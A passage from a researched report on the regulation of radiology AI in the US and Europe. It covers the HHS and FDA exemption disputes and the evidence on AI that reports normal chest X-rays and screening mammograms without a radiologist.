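The next proposal, from the government, would have reduced oversight. On 15 January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), proposed to exempt 83 types of class II device and one unclassified type from 510(k) review. The devices included home ventilators and software for computer-aided detection, diagnosis and triage. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reported that observers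 attributed the plan to Alex Azar, the outgoing health secretary.

For *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, HHS officials took the devices for which the FDA had relaxed its rules during the pandemic and searched for each type in MAUDE, the FDA's database of reported device malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Triage software and software for diagnosing suspected cancers had no reports in ten years, and medical image analyzers had one. HHS concluded that premarket review of such devices was unnecessary.

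HHS's other argument was about cost, and it cited a 2010 survey in which companies put the average cost of bringing a 510(k) device to market at about $31 million, including $24 million for work related to the FDA. HHS acknowledged that the respondents were probably developing unusually innovative products, so the figure may be too high for a typical device.

An absence of MAUDE reports is weak evidence that diagnostic software is safe. Software errors can be harder to notice than a torn glove, because a radiologist may overlook the same tumor the software missed. The ACR later told the FDA that radiologists who do spot an error usually write the correct finding in the report and move on.

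In a letter of 5 March 2021, the ACR, the RSNA and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) asked HHS to reject the plan. The ACR's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021) reports that Howard Fleishon, who had also signed the 2020 letter, did not expect the Biden administration to carry out the plan but wanted the objections on record "in case the proposal resurfaces".

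The government withdrew the proposal on 16 April. In *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), HHS and the FDA reported finding no evidence that HHS had consulted or even notified the FDA. They added that few adverse event reports may simply mean few devices on sale, and that MAUDE gives little information on whether a device works. The original notice also contained mismatched product names and codes.

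HHS and FDA said they reviewed the plan mainly because FDA device staff had raised problems with it and HHS had received dozens of inquiries. They did not name any radiology society. MedTech Dive reported that Baxter, a maker of hospital equipment, and digital health startups had also objected. The withdrawal notice does not show that the radiology societies' letter was the deciding factor.

### Harrison.ai's petition

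In October 2025, the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of the Australian company Harrison.ai for a narrower version of the exemption HHS had tried to make in 2021. The petition covered the same kinds of product: CADe, CADx and CADt software, and CADe/x, which combines detection with diagnosis.

Harrison.ai proposed letting a company with one 510(k) clearance sell further products of these types without a new one. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a clearance for triage software would count only toward other triage software, but a clearance for any of the other three types would count toward all three. A company with a cleared fracture detector could in principle have launched software to diagnose suspected cancer.

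In return, according to the ACR's summary, manufacturers would have to:

- write and carry out a plan for monitoring performance after sale;
- let hospitals export and retrieve the software's results;
- put the instructions for use inside the software;
- sell only to sites with a training program for the device, which would define qualified users as people able to interpret the images without it.

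The last condition limited the petition to assistive tools, because an autonomous product has no such user. The exemption would have been optional, and existing rules on quality systems, device design and reporting would still have applied. According to *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the affected product codes made up about 15% of clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

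Harrison.ai argued that American patients lacked access to AI tools available abroad. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimated that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. It said radiologists in Sydney or London could use software that checks a chest X-ray for a very large number of findings at once. Manufacturers often cut down their products for the American market, seeking clearance for only a few narrow tasks. Harrison.ai's nine US clearances cover 13 indications on chest X-rays and head CTs.

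The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025 alone, so the complaint is stronger when it is about how much each product may do, not how many products there are. But there is a good reason to ask for evidence on every finding. If software checks for 100 findings with 99% specificity on each, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 63% of normal scans.

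The shortage is also an awkward argument for assistive software, because a radiologist still reads every scan and the software helps only if it makes reading faster. Software that removed the need for some readings would help more, but Harrison.ai did not ask for that.

The FDA (2025) published its notice on 29 December and took comments until 27 February 2026. By law, if the agency does not respond within 180 days of receiving such a petition, the exemption takes effect.

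### Two societies, two answers

Developers disagreed in their comments on the petition. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that the AI companies Lunit and Quibim supported it, though Quibim did so on the condition that safeguards were enhanced. Lunit said that repeating the 510(k) process for every minor update or new type of lesion added little safety. It also welcomed the barrier to "unproven manufacturers", which would protect companies that already had a clearance. RevealDx, which had received a clearance that February, asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely because the effectiveness of surveillance after sale was not well established. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organizations, and a patient group also opposed the petition.

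The RSNA (2026) opposed the exemption outright. It argued that a company's success with mammography is little evidence of how its lung-nodule software will perform, because the patients, images and sources of error all differ. Failures may also go unnoticed, because a missed finding or a scan put in the wrong place in the queue does not look like a malfunction. The RSNA said that because monitoring after sale was still underdeveloped, removing premarket review would leave essentially no systematic check.

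The RSNA wanted the FDA to strengthen predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) and make them mandatory. It also wanted hospitals as well as vendors to report unexpected performance directly to the agency, and vendors to publish a history of every version. The society warned that locking an algorithm can increase risk, because patients and protocols change while the algorithm does not. In 2020, it and the ACR had concentrated on the danger of algorithms that change continuously. The two concerns are compatible, since a PCCP allows planned and tested changes, but the later comments put more emphasis on the risk of leaving an algorithm unchanged.

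The ACR neither supported nor opposed the petition. It reported its members' worries, including that the exemption would move responsibility for safety from manufacturers and the FDA to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI. It made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition with changes. It strongly backed the requirement for qualified users and wanted manufacturers to sell exempted devices only to sites that had contractually agreed to take part in a national registry, such as the ACR's.

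The ACR also suggested conditions that would have removed much of what Harrison.ai hoped to gain. An earlier clearance would count only toward the same type of device, with similar technology and in a related clinical area. A company cleared for chest X-rays could not have used that clearance for chest CT. A clearance for a narrow neural network could not have covered a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) unless the new product did a similarly specific task.

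The two societies were closer than their headline positions suggest, though they differed more on the evidence needed before sale. The ACR suggested that if every user could read the images unaided, the FDA might replace its requirement for improved reader performance with tests of the software alone. That would spare companies expensive studies of how radiologists read with and without the software. But a radiologist's ability to read a scan unaided does not show how they will react to the software's marks, and early mammography CAD disappointed even though reader studies had supported it.

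### The FDA's denial

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before it would have taken effect by default. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency cited both legal and public-interest reasons. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 comments had opposed the exemption.

The agency's main reason was that one clearance does not show that a manufacturer can develop the next product properly. A new use may need different clinical expertise, data and methods for establishing the right answer. Software that finds lesions also needs different testing from software that scores a lesion the user has already marked.

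To support this, the FDA looked at every 510(k) it had cleared under one CAD product code over several years. It had put each one on hold during review, partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the submissions came from manufacturers that already had a CAD authorization.

Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that if even experienced companies always fall short, the FDA should examine its own expectations. A hold rate of 100% cannot settle this, because it does not distinguish good submissions from bad ones. It would help to know how many holds led a company to fix a defect or withdraw a claim, and how many only added paperwork for an unchanged product. The figure does count against the petition's central assumption, though, because these companies had not learned from experience to submit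 adequate evidence the first time.

The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice harmful changes in the software. When the agency considers an exemption, one factor is whether users can detect such changes before they cause harm. On a screening mammogram, a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

Finally, Carey reports that manufacturers would have judged their own risks and written their own monitoring plans, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate each plan. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency cited the limitations of monitoring after sale. Several of these reasons resemble the RSNA's, and the FDA said it valued the views in the public comments. Carey, Al-Faruque and Becker's do not credit either society with the decision or mention the 2020 letter.

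The FDA suggested PCCPs as an alternative, along with early talks through its Q-Submission program, in which companies seek feedback before filing. PCCPs were still a proposal when the societies discussed them in 2020. By December 2025, the FDA had received more than 350 submissions with PCCPs and authorized more than 110 devices with them, according to Allyn's report of a session with FDA officials at the RSNA's annual meeting. Companies often use the plans to retrain an algorithm on additional data.

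Harrison.ai replied that PCCPs do not solve its main problem, the evidence the FDA requires for software that covers many findings. It asked the agency to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, make more use of foreign data, and count faster reading as a clinical benefit. Using more foreign data is reasonable if the patients and scanners resemble American ones. The case for testing the software alone depends on the claim that clinicians routinely verify its output, and a reader study is one of the few ways to find out whether they do.

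The company also asked the FDA to record how often manufacturers remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback. This would be useful because nobody can judge the drawbacks of premarket review without knowing what it keeps off the market.

### Autonomous reading in December 2026

None of these disputes produced a pathway for autonomous radiology AI. Allyn reports that at the December 2025 session, Robert Ochs, head of the FDA's radiological health office, described the radiology products on the agency's list of AI devices. These products outline structures and make measurements, help acquire images, or aid triage or interpretation. Ochs mentioned no product that interprets images without a physician.

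Newer technology has so far entered the market in the same supervised role. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the software as a computer-aided detection (CADe) product.

By early December 2026, the FDA had apparently not authorized any radiology software to interpret scans without a physician. This is an inference from the kinds of products that officials and companies describe, and an official's summary of a list with more than 1,200 entries could omit an exception.

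The FDA also seems to have issued no guidance specifically on autonomous reading. The ACR was still asking it to address the subject in 2025, and Ochs referred only to general guidance for developers. The maker of a first rule-out tool would probably have to agree with the agency on the evidence, case by case. It would also struggle to use the 510(k) route, with no earlier rule-out product to cite. The alternatives are premarket approval and a De Novo request, which Orenstein describes as a route for novel, lower-risk devices.

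In 2026, two companies announced FDA Breakthrough Device Designations for software that drafts radiology reports. These announcements could give the impression that autonomous reading was closer. Aidoc announced its designation in June for First Read, which analyzes chest X-rays and drafts report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced its designation in November.

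A Breakthrough designation gives a developer more contact with FDA reviewers and priority when it applies for authorization. It does not permit the company to sell the device, and it does not lower the legal standard of safety and effectiveness. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) states that the company's drafting software is for investigational use only and that a radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report. It adds that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization.

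Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In separate internal tests, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The 63% figure does not show that a radiologist using the drafts would have kept those findings. The announcement also gives no count of false findings in the drafts.

Software that drafts reports still comes closer to autonomous reading than earlier products, because a draft can cover the whole examination. If the FDA clears it, hospitals could compare each draft with the signed report to see which errors radiologists corrected, but this would not reveal the errors they left in.

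## Can AI now report some scans safely without a radiologist?

AI can probably now report some plainly normal chest X-rays and screening mammograms safely without a radiologist. In the best studies, software clears a useful share of normal scans and misses few abnormalities that radiologists would have caught. But radiologists also read the scans in most of these studies, so the results mainly estimate what would have happened if the software had worked alone.

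European regulators have allowed autonomous reporting ahead of the evidence from routine use. The first certificate for a product that reports normal scans without a radiologist came in 2022, two years after the ACR and RSNA said that safe autonomous reading was "a long way off".

### Two European certificates

A company needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the European Union. The mark indicates that the product complies with EU law. For riskier devices, a notified body (an independent organization authorized to assess them) must first review the product. Both autonomous products are in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. Even when a product has the mark, each country still decides who may report a scan.

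Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, received the 2022 certificate for ChestLink. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the certificate covers a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting". ChestLink issues a final report only when it is highly confident that an X-ray shows no abnormality, and a radiologist reports the rest. A hospital runs it on old X-rays, then has staff check its reports on new ones, before letting it report alone.

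Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* reports that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in supervised pilots, with no clinically relevant errors. The company expected fully autonomous use to begin in early 2023, but there seems to be little public evidence that such use became routine. The imaging-software company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

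Vara (2026), a Berlin company, announced the other certificate on 2 September 2026. Its software is allowed to report screening mammograms that it classifies as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist reads all the rest. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* adds that the certificate covers only organized population screening, so it excludes women with symptoms. A monitoring system called ATMON tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests), and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the figures fall outside set limits.

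Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote that screening programs would not adopt the product "tomorrow". National guidelines have to allow it first. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law in Britain currently rules out autonomous reporting of any X-ray because a human operator must sign the final report.

### Chest X-rays

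Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested a commercial AI tool on chest X-rays of 1,529 adults, taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Radiologists had already reported all the X-rays as usual. Thoracic radiologists then re-read them to establish the right answers and judged 1,100 abnormal.

The tool cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which would have saved 7.8% of the reading. It also cleared 10 abnormal ones, so one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), nine of those 10 showed only minor findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear of the spine. The tenth patient had pneumonia, which the hospital's report had also missed.

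The tool identified 99.1% of abnormal X-rays and 99.8% of those with critical findings, compared with 72.3% and 93.5% for the routine reports. This comparison overstates the tool's advantage, because a radiologist may leave a harmless finding out of a report, and the tool achieved its sensitivity by also flagging 309 normal X-rays. Still, 39 routine reports missed a critical finding, while the tool missed one.

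The same group's next study, of 1,961 patients, counted X-rays with harmless findings as acceptable to clear. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that the software could have cleared more than 20% of all X-rays at 98% sensitivity, with fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports. At that sensitivity, it would also have cleared about 25 of the 1,231 X-rays with findings that mattered.

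The researchers also set the software to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 87.2%. At that setting, its mistakes were more serious on average than theirs, probably because radiologists know why the patient had the X-ray. A regulator that required only equal sensitivity would therefore have set the standard too low.

Larger studies are harder to interpret. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, only two of them prospective. In one, at a single hospital in Singapore, software labelled 299 of 12,711 abnormal X-rays (2.4%) as normal. The other, which Vasilev also led, covered 575,549 preventive X-rays in Moscow. Software labelled 54.8% of them as normal, but 290 of those, or about one in 1,100, were abnormal.

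The review gives the Moscow software a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100%. These figures are hard to believe because the review counts all 260,058 X-rays that the software did not clear as abnormal. That would make 45% of X-rays from a general population abnormal, while the review puts the usual prevalence at 1% to 20%. The software missed about 0.5% of the abnormal X-rays if 10% of all the X-rays were abnormal, and about 5% if 1% were.

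The review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but their readiness depends heavily on which system a hospital buys. In an Indian study, software cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays and missed a third of the abnormal ones.

### Screening mammograms

Rule-out suits screening better, because about 97% of mammograms are normal. In most European programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. Three large studies estimate what would happen if software cleared the scans it rated least suspicious.

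Vara cites the German study, PRAIM, in support of its certificate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which followed women at 12 sites where radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's software. Bunk is Vara's chief technology officer. The Spanish trial, AITIC, applied ordinary double reading and an AI strategy to the same women, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). ScreenPoint makes the software used in the trial, which has no certificate for autonomous use. The Norwegian figures come from *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*.

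| Study | Examinations | Share no radiologist would read | Cancers found by radiologists but missed by the AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021–2023, observational | 461,818 | 56.7% | 45 of 2,881 (1.6%) |
| Spain, 2022–2024, prospective | 31,301 | 63.6% | 11 of about 197 (6%) |
| Norway, 2004–2021, retrospective | 1,017,208 | 70% | 107 of 5,977 (1.8%) |

Radiologists read every scan in all three studies. The Spanish total of 197 is an estimate from the reported detection rate.

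In Spain, the AI strategy found more cancers overall, 7.3 per 1,000 women compared with 6.3, because radiologists had AI support when they read the remaining scans. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. ScreenPoint says that double reading without AI missed 54 cancers, while the AI strategy missed 11. The detection rates imply only about 30 extra cancers, not 43, so the two sets of figures may be based on different definitions.

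The German results show more clearly that the extra cancers are found because AI supports radiologists. When radiologists called a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again, and these second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI support than without it. The gain was still 16.7% in a calculation that assumed no radiologist read the scans the software had tagged normal. A screening program could therefore keep nearly all of the gain while radiologists read far fewer scans, though leaving those scans unread would save time without finding more cancers.

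These comparisons also leave out cancers that the radiologists missed. Some of those are found before the next screening and are called interval cancers. In Norway, the software would have cleared the scans in 625 of 1,812 interval cancer cases. Including interval cancers raises the share of all known cancers that the software would have cleared from 1.8% to 9.4%.

Those 625 women would have been no worse off, since two radiologists had already missed their cancers or had nothing visible to find. But some of the other 107 cases were not subtle, and in 12 of them both radiologists had marked the scan as suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine interval cancers in Germany after two to three years of follow-up.

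### Supporting a reader and replacing one

The strongest trial of AI in mammography measured interval cancers, but it did not test autonomous reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reported on about 106,000 women in Sweden who were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

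*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the trial's software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, so at least one radiologist read every scan. The software also gave the radiologists decision support. In Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, an expert stressed that the AI was "not a substitute" in spirit and put the reduction in reading at 44%.

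The trial is good evidence that AI can replace the second reader on most scans, but it doesn't show that AI can replace a sole reader. It also weakens the case for autonomous reading in Europe, because screening programs there can cut radiologists' reading by nearly half while a radiologist still reads every scan. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, rule-out would offer more benefit than in Europe but leave patients with less protection if it failed.

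### Arguments against insisting on a radiologist

Critics of the societies' position can point out that radiologists miss things too. In their 2020 letter, the societies asked for software as safe as the physicians it replaces, and the chest X-ray tool arguably met that standard on the Danish figures. The best reply is that a tool given only the image cannot recommend further tests based on the patient's history and symptoms. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. The doctor who ordered the X-ray can still recommend that scan, however, and Nash and colleagues propose letting that doctor ask for a radiologist's review.

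The letter's concern about secondary findings applies less to these chest tools than to software that checks only for brain bleeds, because most of the chest systems that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed check for many kinds of abnormality.

Another objection is that a radiologist who trusts the software provides less protection than the societies assume. Data from Eisemann and colleagues are consistent with this. Radiologists using Vara's viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert. Among scans tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations when at least one of them used the viewer, and 25 in 107,164 when none did. The detection rate was about 45% lower with the viewer.

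The software may not have caused the difference, because the counts are small and radiologists chose which scans to read with it. Radiologists also rejected just over half of the alerts they saw, so they did not simply obey the software. If the tag does make radiologists less careful, a hospital could remove the radiologist, or it could hide the tag until the radiologist has made a decision, as Vara's software already does with its alerts.

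Waiting can also harm patients where radiologists are scarce. Nash and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall of radiologists in Britain and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, the choice is between a software report today and a radiologist's report next month. Triage software partly meets this objection because it can move the most suspicious X-rays forward while radiologists still read them all. But it doesn't shorten the queue, and patients with subtle disease may still wait at the back.

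Radiologists also have a financial interest. Many American radiologists earn a fee for each scan they interpret, and normal scans are often the quickest to read. Requiring a physician to confirm every result protects that income as well as patients. This is a good reason to examine the societies' claims closely, but it cannot show that they are wrong. Vara and ScreenPoint have the opposite interest, and much of the evidence for autonomous mammography comes from studies of their products. Not all radiologists oppose autonomous reporting. The RSNA published both Danish studies in its journal, and Nash and colleagues, several of whom work in radiology departments, want Britain to define the conditions under which its law could change.

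### Responsibility and repeated errors

Even if software misses fewer abnormalities than a radiologist, it is harder to say who is responsible for the ones it misses. Instructions for current products typically make the health professional responsible for every decision. Nash and colleagues note that this makes little sense when no professional has looked at the scan, and that people disagree over whether the manufacturer or the hospital should be liable.

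Software can also repeat one mistake across many hospitals. Vara says screening programs use its products for more than 250,000 exams a month. At the cancer rate in the German study, about 1,550 of those women would have a cancer that screening normally finds, and the software would tag about 24 of them as normal. If a faulty update raised its miss rate from 1.6% to 5%, that number would rise to about 78. A radiologist whose miss rate rose by the same amount would affect far fewer women.

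ATMON is meant to catch such a change, but it would show up slowly in one site's cancer detection rate. A site that screens 2,000 women a month finds about 12 cancers in that time. With the faulty update, it would miss less than one additional cancer every two months, much less than the ordinary monthly variation. Vara would have to combine data from many sites, or radiologists would have to re-read a random sample of cleared scans, as Nash and colleagues recommend.

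### What the societies have said since

In January 2024, the ACR and RSNA joined radiology societies from Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand in a statement on developing, buying and monitoring AI. According to Imaging Technology News (2024), the statement suggests ways to assess whether a tool is suitable for "possible autonomous function". In 2020 the ACR and RSNA had called it premature for the FDA even to consider most autonomous tools, so the statement marks a change in emphasis, though it does not endorse such tools.

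The ACR and RSNA have remained cautious on related questions. The ACR's 2026 practice parameter does not allow for ChestLink or Vara's autonomous mode. The RSNA opposed looser FDA review in 2026, even for software that radiologists supervise. Its press releases on the Danish studies are more favorable to autonomous reading, but they convey the researchers' views. In another RSNA release, Plesner said that AI was effective at identifying normal chest X-rays but "should not be autonomous for making diagnoses". The two European certificates make the same distinction. Both products may report a scan as normal but must leave anything suspicious to a radiologist.
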